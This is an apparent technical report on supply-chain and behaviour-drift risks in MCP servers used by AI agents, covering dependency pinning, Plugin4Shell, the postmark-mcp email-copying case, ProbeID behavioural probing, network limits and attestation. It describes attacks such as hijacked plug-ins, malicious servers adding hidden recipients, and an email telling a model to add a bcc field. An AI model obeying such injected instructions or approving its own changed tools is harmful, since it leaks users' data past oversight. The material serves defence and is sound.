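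If a package's hash is recorded, the installer checks the downloaded file against it before running any of the code. Schütze notes that this would protect the user even if an intruder took over PyPI or GitHub. A lock file extends the check to all dependencies, direct and indirect. *Maven-Lockfile* (2025) explains that an ordinary version pin does not fix the versions of indirect dependencies. Not every lock file contains hashes, though. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool*, updated in March 2026, lists several package managers that still lack some of these functions.

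A container image bundles a program with its dependencies and the system files it needs, and the image's digest is a hash of that bundle. Docker (2025) also ties each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to a Git commit, so a user can trace an image back to its source. Rebuilding an image from the same commit can produce a different digest, because the build may fetch newer dependencies.

### One release, fifteen sets of dependencies

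Pinning an MCP server to one release does not necessarily pin its dependencies. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found in the company's lab. An administrator's workstation had an MCP server pinned to one release. Although nobody changed the configuration, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. These included the cryptography library, a library for the tokens that prove a user's identity, and the MCP software kit itself.

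The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads a Python package and runs it from one line of configuration. AI coding assistants on the workstation used it to start their servers. Every line named an exact release tag, PyPI version or commit. One community project had a lock file with hashes, but uvx ignored this file and installed from the package's declared dependencies. Therefore, whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose roughly 60 packages from PyPI again.

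Anugerah and Martin-Jones estimate that a single version of webpack, a popular JavaScript tool, has millions of potential dependency graphs, depending on the circumstances of installation.

The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, usually from a cached environment without rebuilding it. Even so, the cache contained 19 separate builds of one unchanged release, or roughly one new build every two days. That frequency matters because a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it.

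Suppose a machine rebuilds its environment every *T* hours, and a hijacked version of one of its dependencies stays available for *w* hours, with *w* smaller than *T*. The chance that a rebuild falls in that window is *w*/*T*. With a rebuild every 48 hours and a window of two hours, it is about 4%. For a company with 100 such workstations that rebuild at unrelated times, the chance that at least one installs the hijacked version is

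1 − (1 − 2/48)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Attackers have already hijacked packages that MCP servers use. In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 popular packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* found that the compromised packages were indirect dependencies of the official MCP software development kit for TypeScript. Zorz reports that in June 2026 a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

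Such code would have had extensive access on Corelight's workstation, because a server's dependencies run with the same access as the server. In one week, the servers there connected to the firewall and ten other management systems over 1,600 times.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry at every launch, at every installation or whenever somebody builds the image. The degree of exposure differs, because a server that fetches packages only at installation can't change between launches, although two employees who install it may end up with different code. The sample isn't random, so 23 of 35 is only a rough guide to how common the problem is.

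Lagermann also told Zorz that every administrator he had talked to used at least one server with this issue. That fits the review, since an administrator who picked three servers at random from a population like Corelight's would have a 96% chance of getting at least one with the issue.

As a remedy, Corelight pinned each of five servers to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed program directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages always matched the one from installation day. That result is expected when nothing fetches new packages, so it mainly confirms that no forgotten updater was still running. It doesn't show whether the installed packages were safe to begin with.

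Lagermann notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that share them. One company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for this issue, and another vendor is completely repackaging its server.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing comparison

In Corelight's case, the commit pin worked but covered too little. Four coding agents had a more basic problem, which the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026 as Plugin4Shell.

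Coding agents can install plug-ins from a marketplace, which lists where to fetch each one. A careful marketplace reviews a plug-in and pins the commit it reviewed. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all fetched the pinned commit without checking that they had received it. Git can resolve the same text in more than one way, so whoever controlled the plug-in's repository could make the request lead to other code. The agent then reported that it had installed the pinned commit. The attack required no click from users who already had the plug-in.

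Write *p* for the pinned commit and *r* for the commit that is actually in the plug-in's folder after the download. The agents were missing one condition:

install only if *r* = *p*.

According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is one line of code. The agent gets the current commit ID from Git and stops if it doesn't match the pinned one. Pinning failed in the four products because they didn't compare the approved ID they already had with the actual one, which they could easily have obtained.

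AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September and published the results on 6 October:

| Agent | Status | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes don't mention it |
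| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the change publicly, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | The changelog has no entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it is retiring the product |

Digital Matters found no CVE number for the flaw and no security advisory from any of the four vendors, so a company that relies on vulnerability lists to decide when to update would not have been prompted to install the fixed versions. GitHub's documentation described a pinned Copilot plug-in as unaffected by later changes in the repository's branches.

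A marketplace can't fix this with more careful review, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. According to AIR, a marketplace could block one variant of the attack by accepting plug-ins only from hosts that reject the misleading names. That would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

The attacker has to control the plug-in's repository. AIR, a security vendor, says that 925 skills (small packages of instructions and code for agents) had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These figures are AIR's own, and it sells a marketplace and a filter against this kind of attack. The evidence that the comparison was missing is much stronger than the evidence for these figures, since OpenAI's public change adds that check.

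### Two earlier cases

The email server that secretly copies every message is a real package called postmark-mcp, which sends email through the Postmark service. Researchers discovered the copying in September 2025. Bishop Fox's *Otto-Support* recounts that the package worked properly for 15 versions. In version 1.0.16, its developer added code that copied every outgoing email to an address the attacker controlled. Bishop Fox describes it as apparently the first documented case of a malicious MCP server harvesting data in the wild.

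The package impersonated Postmark's official one by copying its code and adding a single line, according to Radware's *MCP and the Supply-Chain Problem*. Argument validation in the client would have found nothing wrong, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving an ordinary call. A hash of the tool definitions would also have matched, as long as the server kept sending the same definitions.

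A version pin would have protected anyone who had installed one of the 15 clean versions and stayed on it. It wouldn't have helped someone who first installed the package at 1.0.16, since the pin would have kept the malicious version in place. It also wouldn't have helped someone who moved the pin to 1.0.16 without reading the change, although few malicious changes are easier to spot than a single line added to an email function.

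Bishop Fox reports that users who had pinned an earlier version were unaffected, even though the developer was the attacker. Its conclusion that review, pinning and testing weren't designed for this case is therefore too pessimistic about pinning.

However, a company can pin only the servers it knows about. ReversingLabs quotes Idan Dardikman of Koi Security, which discovered the theft, as saying that MCP servers "don't appear in any asset inventory". An employee can add one to a coding assistant in a minute without telling anybody.

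The other case, CVE-2025-54136, was a flaw in how the code editor Cursor recorded approvals. Glasp's *MCP Security in 2026* lists it as one of four numbered flaws from 2025 in software around MCP. Cursor tied a user's approval of a server to the server's name in the settings, not to the command that the editor would run. If the command under the name "office-mail" later changed, the old approval still counted. Somebody who could edit the settings file, perhaps because a team kept it in a shared repository, could therefore replace a harmless command with a different one, and the user would not see a new approval prompt.

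Pinning the exact command, including its arguments, would have protected everyone who had approved the harmless entry. Pinning the version of the server's package wouldn't have, because the version number is part of the line that the attacker replaces. The second server in jkelly-dev1's test also inherited an approval, by using the first server's name.

### Frozen code misses repairs

Freezing a server also preserves any flaws it already has. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive, were older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day. A lock file records the versions that the project's maintainers chose when they last updated it, which may have been months earlier.

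A careful user who pins a server can miss later fixes, as the MCP project's own Git server shows. A company might sensibly have pinned version 2025.12.18, which repaired the restriction limiting the server to one repository. It would then have missed later fixes for two other problems: the server could add files from outside the repository, and a nested `.git` file let it out of the permitted repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that the nested-file problem lasted until version 2026.10.28. An uncached launcher with no version number would have picked up both fixes automatically.

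The same thing happens in older software. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) calls a pin stale if a newer version of the dependency already existed when the developer published the software that uses it. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the logging package Log4j, became public in 2021. Anugerah and Martin-Jones report that three years later, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, and that 94.9% of vulnerable open-source downloads were old versions of packages that had since received a fix. These figures show that many people fail to move to a fixed version when one exists, but they don't show how many of the downloads came from pins.

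### What "Pinning Is Futile" measured

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) makes the best-known argument against pinning. It uses data from npm to study whether pinning a project's direct dependencies reduces its exposure to malicious updates, and what drawbacks pinning has. Most npm projects declare a range of versions for their dependencies. The range `^1.2.0`, for example, allows any version from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0. A dependency with such a range is called floating because the next installation may pick up a newer version.

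He and colleagues took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects that use npm. They reconstructed which versions npm would have installed at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. For each project they did this once with its real declarations and once with every direct dependency pinned, assuming that nobody updated the pins in between. The averages per project were:

| Average per project | Real declarations | Direct dependencies pinned |
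|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies in the whole tree | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.38 | 23.51 |

Pinning reduced the number of floating dependencies by about 1%, while the number with known vulnerabilities rose by 27%. The reduction was small because a project's developers set version ranges only for its direct dependencies. The median GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, whose version ranges were set by other people.

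In large trees, pinning even increased the number of floating dependencies. He and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which *F* is the number of floating dependencies and *n* is the number of packages in the tree. The estimated effect of pinning is

change in ln(*F* + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 ln(*n*).

This works out at roughly 28% fewer floating dependencies for a tree of 10 packages, 12% fewer for 100 packages, and 6% more for 1,000. The effect changes sign at 498 packages by He and colleagues' calculation (the rounded coefficients above give about 480), and 26% of the GitHub projects had trees at least that large.

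The increase comes from how npm handles version conflicts. Suppose `office-mail` were a JavaScript package that needs a text parser, and its mail library needs version 2.3 or later of the same parser. If `office-mail` accepts any 2.x version, npm can install one copy, say 2.5, for both. If `office-mail` pins version 2.1, npm must install 2.1 for the server and 2.5 for the mail library. The second copy may bring in more packages with their own version ranges, and each range could let in a malicious update.

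The title "Pinning Is Futile" shouldn't be generalised to all MCP servers. Hao He and colleagues say that only npm can install several versions of one package side by side. Most other package managers have to find a single version that works for every package that depends on it. Pinning direct dependencies there would reduce the risk slightly rather than raise it, though version conflicts would be harder to resolve. Corelight's server, which had 69 packages, was written in Python, so npm's behaviour doesn't apply to it. The study also counts opportunities for attack and treats every package as an equally likely target, so it doesn't measure how many attacks pinning would have stopped. A direct pin to postmark-mcp 1.0.15, for example, kept out the malicious 1.0.16 release.

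The study by He and colleagues tests only pins on direct dependencies. They recommend that application developers freeze the whole dependency tree with a shared lock file, which effectively pins the indirect dependencies too and stops automatic updates on a new machine. Of the GitHub projects in their sample, 44.21% kept such a file in the repository. Their finding is therefore an argument against pinning only direct dependencies, and it is consistent with what happened at Corelight, where the vendor's package stayed the same but a third of the packages changed.

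Lock files are meant for applications. An author's `package-lock.json` has no effect when other people install the published package from npm. An MCP server is a complete application to its user, but its author usually distributes it as a package, so the dependency versions the author locked don't apply to the user's installation. Corelight ran into the same problem in Python.

He et al. suggest changing npm so that package authors can pass on their lock files. In a second simulation, they modelled attacks on the 1,000 npm packages whose compromise would spread furthest. Without any defence, a successful attack reached 1.93% of all npm downloads on average. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned and reviewed their direct dependencies, the risk fell by 30%. If they could also pin indirect dependencies and pass those pins on, it fell by 76%. The simulation optimistically assumes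 that these maintainers recognise every malicious update immediately, but the assumption applies to both figures, so comparing them is still informative.

### Keeping a frozen server up to date

Until package managers pass lock files on, the company has to install `office-mail` from the vendor's lock file or its own, and launch the installed copy. It then also has to keep that copy up to date, which the launcher used to do badly. Part of this work is easy to automate. CNCF uses a program called Renovate, which proposes an edit to the pin whenever a new version appears, so the project can stay current without relying on a movable tag. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night, updates any affected server the next morning, and logs the changes.

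How long to wait before accepting an update depends on how long malicious releases stay available. He et al. cite an average of 209 days from research published in 2020, whereas Zorz writes of minutes or hours. Where removal is fast, a short delay avoids most hijacked releases. The package manager pnpm holds back releases less than a day old by default, according to OpenTelemetry's *Supply-chain security*. A delay would have helped little against postmark-mcp if nobody had examined version 1.0.16 in the meantime.

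## When behaviour changes behind an unchanged definition

The vendor could start copying the office assistant's outgoing emails to a stranger tonight without changing a letter of the `send_email` definition. The definition is only text, and a separate piece of code, the handler, runs when a call arrives. Write *d* for the definition and *f* for the handler's behaviour, meaning the response and the side effects that each call produces. A pin on the definition tests whether

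H(C(*d* today)) = H(C(*d* at approval)),

and *f* appears on neither side. Suppose the agent emails the paper invoice's total to accounts, once through an honest handler and once through a handler that adds a hidden copy:

| | Honest handler | Handler with a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The approved text | The approved text |
| Call | To `accounts@example.com` | To `accounts@example.com` |
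| Response to the client | "Email sent" | "Email sent" |
| Recipients passed to the mail service | Accounts | Accounts and a stranger |

Only the last row differs, and the client normally has no access to it.

Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp added such a copy and nothing else, according to Koi. Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident, so users had no official package there to compare it with. The thief had to publish a new version, but the operator of a hosted server can change what it does without publishing anything. The operator can replace the code, switch to another data source, or start keeping the text of every email in the server's logs.

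Running the server locally removes only some of this freedom, because a local program can still fetch data or more code from the internet each time it runs. *MCP-38* also warns of gradual drift, in which each change is too small to raise an alarm.

### Honest releases with the same definition

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares real releases whose relevant tool definitions were identical. In the MCP project's Git server, version 2025.11.25 read a certain argument as a Git option and created a file, while version 2025.12.18 rejected the same call. In DBHub, a database server, version 0.22.2 changed the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 blocked the change. Both updates made the servers safer, but a hash of the definition would not have detected them, and it would not detect a harmful change either.

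An ordinary call contains a tool name and arguments but doesn't identify the code meant to handle it. Kim and Kang put two copies of version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server and two copies of version 1.4 behind a load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines. If a call doesn't specify whether a new repository is private, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. A model that had read the version 1.4 definition left the field out, which was correct under that definition. Whenever the load balancer sent the call to a version 1.3 copy, the server requested a public repository.

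The two versions have different definitions, but the client had fetched only the new one, so a pin would have matched. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) notes that since the July 2026 revision, any copy of a server can answer any request. This makes it easier to run a mixture of versions. An easy precaution is to include security settings in the call. With `private: true` in the arguments, both versions requested a private repository.

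### ProbeID, step by step

If the definition can't reveal a change in behaviour, a client can test the behaviour itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, published in October, do this by comparing a tool's answers with answers recorded at approval. Their method also covers impostors that copy a trusted tool's description, so it can choose among several candidates:

1. At approval, a program generates test calls, or probes, from the tool's schema. It tries boundary values, permitted options, and optional fields both present and absent. It stores the probes and the tool's answers in a bank.
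2. The program cleans each answer by dropping twelve kinds of field that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers. It also sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals.
3. Before the agent uses the tool, the program draws a secret random sample of *m* probes from the bank and sends them to every candidate.
4. It scores each answer against the stored one, from 0 for the same answer to 1 for a completely different one. If one of four fields differs, the score is 0.25. A candidate's distance is its average score over the *m* probes.
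5. It accepts the candidate with the smallest distance, provided that this distance is below a limit and clearly smaller than the next one. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or another method has to decide. A lone candidate only has to stay below the limit.

The program picks the right tool with probability at least 1 − δ if

*m* > (2/γ²) ln(2(*n* + *k*)/δ).

Here *n* is the number of tools in the registry and *k* is the number of impostors added to it, so there are at most *n* + *k* candidates. δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong choice, and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin γ is the smallest amount by which a wrong candidate's expected distance exceeds the right tool's.

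The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. The average of *m* independent scores between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2*m*ε²). The chance of any such miss across all candidates is at most 2(*n* + *k*) exp(−2*m*ε²). If every average lies within γ/2 of its expected value, the right tool has the smallest distance. Setting ε to γ/2 and the total chance of a miss to δ gives the bound.

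For ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 400, or about 5.99. The program then needs 48 probes with γ = 0.5 and 1,199 with γ = 0.1. Adding impostors increases the number of probes much less than shrinking the margin does. With a hundred candidates and γ = 0.5, the program needs only 67. But each candidate has to answer every probe, so 48 probes for ten candidates require 480 calls.

The bound assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates. When the vendor changes a hosted server, the only candidate is the changed one. Chen and colleagues' limit for a lone candidate leads to the same formula with *n* + *k* = 1, which gives 30 probes for γ = 0.5 and 738 for γ = 0.1. A server that gives completely different answers to one input in twenty has a margin of 0.05 and would need 2,952 probes. In a test with banks of at most 512 probes, changes to one input in twenty went unnoticed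 on 14 of 22 local tools.

The probes must stay secret because a dishonest server could answer known probes correctly and misbehave on everything else. If it behaves correctly on a share ρ of the inputs, all *m* random probes miss the bad part with probability ρ^*m*, which is about 19% for ρ = 0.9 and 16 probes. But the server receives every probe, so repeated checks gradually reveal the probe bank, and the guarantee doesn't cover a server that adapts to the probes it has seen.

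### Eleven weeks of real tools

Chen and colleagues ran 16 published servers on their own machine, each pinned to an exact version. They recorded the answers of 59 tools and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation:

| Tools | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Different readings and forecasts | New weather |
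| A recommender for Amazon's cloud documentation | Distance of 0.10 after one day, 1.00 by day 55 | Probably the online service behind it |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | Differently worded error messages | A reinstallation of the same server versions, which didn't fix the version of a dependency |

The weather tools were working as intended, and one of them reached the maximum distance of 1.00 in normal operation. Distance alone therefore can't distinguish new data from a new function, and none of these results is evidence of malice.

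A company can better distinguish changes in the program from changes in the data by keeping the data fixed. Invoice 2087 should always have the same text, so any change in the answer to `read_invoice(2087)` deserves attention. The results of `search_mail` change daily, but a test mailbox with fixed contents should always give the same results, so a different answer suggests that the program changed. For live data such as weather, the company can check the form of the answer or compare the values with a second source. The documentation recommender is a hard case. Two other tools on the same server didn't change, which is consistent with a change in the online service, but repeated calls can't show whether the new recommendations are good.

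*MCPShield* (2026) uses a language model to compare a server's recent behaviour with its behaviour in an earlier period and score the drift from 1 to 5. It instructs the model to give high scores only to behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects, so a change alone doesn't count as malicious. This method depends on the model's judgement and on records detailed enough to include the side effects.

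In the eleven-week study, Chen and colleagues applied a check with at most 32 probes to the final answers, and it refused only three of the seven changed tools. The other four had too few probes or too much normal variation for the check to refuse them. Ten of the 35 tools with perfectly stable answers had returned an error message for every probe, so their stability shows little about what they do with valid input.

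### Wrong answers in an agent's work

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 16 tasks to an agent that used the open model Qwen2.5-32B. The tasks used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. The researchers replaced the genuine servers with altered ones that had the same names and definitions, then repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers to find out which answers had been wrong.

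| Comparison with the stored answers | Maximum probes per check | Wrong answers received | Tasks affected | Calls refused | Total probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance | 32 | 35 | 13 of 16 | 31 | 8,398 |
| Distance | 512 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
| Exact equality | 32 | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

Verification cut the number of corrupted tasks from 15 to 9 but required over 100,000 extra calls. A simple exact-match test of each answer did about as well with a fifteenth of the calls. In a separate run with genuine servers, the 512-probe check made 269 decisions without a false alarm.

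Exact equality works well for calculators because they always give the same answer to the same input. On a different benchmark, with four impostors per tool, Chen and colleagues added ten varying fields that the cleaning step didn't recognise. Exact equality then picked the right tool in 8.3% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the distance.

The wrong answers that got past the 512-probe check came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a stored matrix, but the probes named matrices that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The other converts units in batches, and its probe bank had only seven probes, none of which reached the altered conversions. More samples from the same banks would not have caught the errors. The benchmark rated every task a success with or without the altered servers, so a company that monitors only whether tasks finish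 could miss the problem.

### Testing a tool that sends email

ProbeID can't catch the hidden copy in `send_email` because the response is the same with or without it, so the distance is zero however many probes the company sends. Chen and colleagues exclude side effects that never appear in a response. The method also fails if the reference is recorded from a bad tool. If the company had recorded its reference from postmark-mcp 1.0.16, the malicious version would have passed every later check.

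The probes would also send real emails. For tools that store or change data, Chen and colleagues recommend probing a resettable test copy, and abstaining if none is available. They tested this with a counter that adds to a running total with each call. When the probes shared one session, the genuine counter's outputs did not match its earlier ones, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. With a fresh copy for each series of probes, ProbeID identified the genuine counter every time. Testing a hosted server this way requires the vendor's help, and a dishonest vendor can run clean code in the test environment.

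If the company runs the server itself, it can connect the test copy to a dummy mail service that records every recipient. If the server copies every email to an extra address, that address will appear in the record of the first test email. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a similar test environment, with a logger that records the requests MCP servers send to outside services. Code that activates only on a certain date or for a real customer's address would still pass the test, so the company has reason to keep monitoring the server's outgoing requests in normal use.

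### Self-hosting and limits on network access

If a company hosts a server itself, the vendor cannot suddenly replace the program, but the company still has to trust the code it approved and every outside service that code contacts. In the eleven-week study, the researchers hosted all the servers themselves, and four of the seven changes still came from data or services elsewhere.

A container can limit what a self-hosted server reaches. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends read-only files by default, a list of permitted network destinations, and no access to the host machine's credentials. *AgentBound* (2025) starts each server with no privileges and adds only those that its manifest lists and the user accepts. The manifest describes the capabilities the server requires and is separate from the tool definitions.

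In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested a list of permitted destinations against 91 variants of malicious tools they had generated. The list stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. They also tested Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which enforces such limits in the operating system. With its strictest settings, it blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted host. But a signed text-recognition tool kept documents from earlier calls and added them to its next request to the permitted recognition service. This leaked the documents in every trial, under all seven configurations.

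The hidden copy in `send_email` also goes to a permitted host, because the server has to reach the mail service and the mail service delivers the copy. A container that allowed only Postmark's address would not have stopped postmark-mcp from stealing email. A proxy between the server and the mail service could stop it by comparing the recipients in the outgoing request with those in the agent's call. So could a mail account that can send only to approved addresses.

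Aun and colleagues propose a stronger form of isolation, called germline execution. For each call, the system starts copies of the tool from a process that has never held user data. Each copy receives only the data that its destination may have, and the system discards the copy afterwards. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the defences they compared it with leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The design assumes that the copies are properly confined and that the data is labelled correctly. It also does not cover harmful commands to permitted destinations. Adding an extra recipient to an email is such a command, because the mail service is already allowed to have the email.

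### Remote attestation of the running code

For a hosted server, the company can ask for cryptographic evidence of which program is running. The vendor runs the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. When the program loads, the environment computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The program can then request a signed report that contains the measurement and a hash of a particular input and output. The client checks the signature against the platform's published keys and compares the measurement with the expected one.

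Jin and colleagues used this to prove that an agent's operator had run a particular safety filter. In their tests, the client's checks caught every altered filter, report and response. The protected environment made responses and filtering 25% to 38% slower, and each report added a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server, mainly because the whole program had to fit in protected memory.

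Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), who work for a confidential-computing company, write in *AMD SEV-SNP* that relying on a valid attestation report still means trusting the chip maker, whoever physically holds the machine, and the program's own code. They describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the approved program secretly copies data, the report will still correctly confirm that this program is running. Researchers have also extracted the secret needed to forge reports from the first generation of these AMD chips.

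Physical access is a further weakness. Siddique cites TEE.fail, a 2025 attack that used a device costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attacker has to insert the device between the memory modules and their slots. A guarded data centre therefore gives some protection, and a company that distrusts its vendor should prefer a report from a machine in a large cloud provider's data centre to one from a machine in the vendor's own building.

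The measurement also describes the program as it was when it loaded. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that attestation has to cover a program's behaviour while it runs as well as its state at startup. A program that downloads more code later can keep its original measurement, and the vendor can move the service to another machine after the client has checked the first.

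In *ACLE-MCP*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) address the switch between machines by tying permission for each call to a recent attestation report. In their tests, a check made only at connection let a substituted server through. When they accepted reports up to 50 milliseconds old, the system blocked every case in which the server changed between the report and the call. With a limit of half a second it blocked 60% of these cases, and with a limit of five seconds it blocked none. They simulated the attestation and set the delays themselves, so the percentages won't carry over to real services, but an old report is clearly not enough to show that the server is unchanged when a new call is made.

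Adoption of attestation in MCP is at an early stage. Siddique presents cMCP, an open-source gateway that produces attested records of tool calls, but as of July 2026 the attestation covered only the gateway, with the tool server planned for a later phase. *attestable-mcp-server*, listed in Metorial's directory of MCP servers, lets clients check the code it is running. MCP also has a security group whose scope includes both server attestation and behaviour changes after approval. A buyer also has to ask what a product means by "attestation". In *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the client checks a signed statement about the server and a list of permitted tools, which doesn't establish what code the server is running.

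Even with full attestation, the company needs to know which measurement to expect. If the vendor supplies it, the company learns only that the vendor is running the program it chose. A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source code into the same bytes and compute the measurement independently. This requires fixed versions of the compiler and every dependency, and a build process that leaves out details such as the current time. Without such a process, the measurements can differ even if the vendor is honest. A match links the running program to its source code, but somebody still has to read that source and notice a line that adds a recipient.

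## Reviewing tools again when they change

The office assistant's client fetches the tool list and finds that `send_email` has a new optional argument, `bcc`, which takes an address for a hidden copy. According to the vendor's release notes, customers wanted to send copies of their mail to an archive. That is plausible, but someone trying to steal mail would want the same argument. The hash no longer matches the pin, so the client withholds the new definition. Someone now has to decide what to do with it, while employees still need to send email.

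### One change from trigger to decision

A changed hash is the most common reason for a re-review. A company may also want one when the vendor releases a new package, moves the server to another host, asks for wider access to the mail account or sells the business. These can all happen without changing the tool definitions, so a company that reviews tools again only when a hash changes will miss them.

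trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a post on a security blog, suggests sorting changed definitions by version number. If the server's version number has gone up, the change goes into an ordinary re-approval queue. If the text has changed under the old number, the security team gets an alert. This removes much of the noise, because maintainers often reword descriptions in a new release. It does little against a deliberate attacker, since the server reports its own version number and a malicious author can simply raise it. The thief behind postmark-mcp published a new version too. The queue therefore needs reading as careful as the alerts.

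The reviewer should start from the exact difference between the old and new definitions:

```diff
   "properties": {
     "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address" },
+    "bcc": { "type": "string", "description": "Address for a hidden copy" },
     "subject": { "type": "string" },
```

This is the whole change. The `bcc` argument is optional because the `required` list hasn't changed, and it has no default value that the server might fill in. If the company runs the package on its own machine, the reviewer can also read the code to see what it does with `bcc`.

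The difference doesn't reveal what the change does to the company's own rules. The standing rule forbids recipients outside the address book, and the rule for the paper invoice allows emails to accounts. Both test only `to`. Once the new definition is in force, a call addressed to accounts with a hidden copy to `payments@example.net` satisfies both rules, and the checker sends it. Nobody has weakened a rule, but the tool has acquired a second way to name a recipient. The reviewer therefore has to go through every rule that mentions the tool. If the company does want an archive, it could approve the change together with one more line:

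```
every task:  forbid send_email when to is not in address_book
every task:  forbid send_email when bcc is present and bcc != "archive@example.com"
this task:   allow  send_email when to == "accounts@example.com"
otherwise:   block
```

The employee using the assistant is badly placed to decide whether to approve a changed tool. She wants to send an invoice, and the quickest way to get rid of a prompt is to accept it. Whoever is responsible for the assistant is more likely to know whether anyone needs hidden copies and which rules depend on the tool. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes the security company's wrapper for MCP clients, which pins a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval for updates but doesn't specify who must approve them. A program can also decide, as in OpenAI's plugin directory, but the agent that will use the tool shouldn't, because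 the new text might contain an argument for approving it.

### What the agent can do in the meantime

Blocking `send_email` until the review is over would be safe and annoying. Often the client can keep giving the model the old definition instead. Whether that works depends on the kind of change:

| Change to `send_email` | Do calls based on the old definition still work? | Sensible arrangement during the review |
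|---|---|---|
| New optional argument `bcc` | Yes | Keep the old definition |
| Reworded description | Yes | Keep the old definition |
| New required argument `reason` | No, the server rejects them | Block the tool |
| `to` renamed `recipient` | No | Block the tool |
| Tool deleted | No | Remove the tool |

The client also has to validate calls against the old schema during this time. Otherwise a stranger could send an email telling the model to add a `bcc` field, and the server, which already accepts the field, would act on it. Keeping the old definition doesn't change the server's code, which needs its own review.

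An approval may turn out to be a mistake, so the company needs a way to withdraw it. Deleting the tool from the client's settings is only part of the job:

1. Record the hash as rejected, so that a colleague can't approve the same definition next week.
2. Make every client discard its stored tool list, which it might otherwise use until the list's lifetime runs out.
3. Cancel the server's access to the mail account. A vendor that hosts the server may still hold a working access token after the company has removed the tool.
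4. Search the logs for calls made under the withdrawn definition, and check where those emails went.

A withdrawn approval shouldn't be restored just because a server with the same name appears. Over 89 days of registry records, Gautam Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* counted 778 cases in which a server disappeared and later returned, 43 of them with a changed entry. The risk is small, because most of the disappearances were probably technical glitches and a publisher has to control the account or domain in a server's name to use it. Tying approvals to hashes and addresses instead of names easily removes this risk.

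### How much changes between versions

Obada Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* is a census of the official registry in August 2026, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or internet addresses at some point, and 40.6% had done so silently, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. For 370 servers (4.2%), the declared address moved to a different host.

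These figures describe registry entries, which don't include tool definitions, so the census can't show how many servers changed the text that a model reads. For example, a new `bcc` parameter in a `send_email` tool would not appear in the census.

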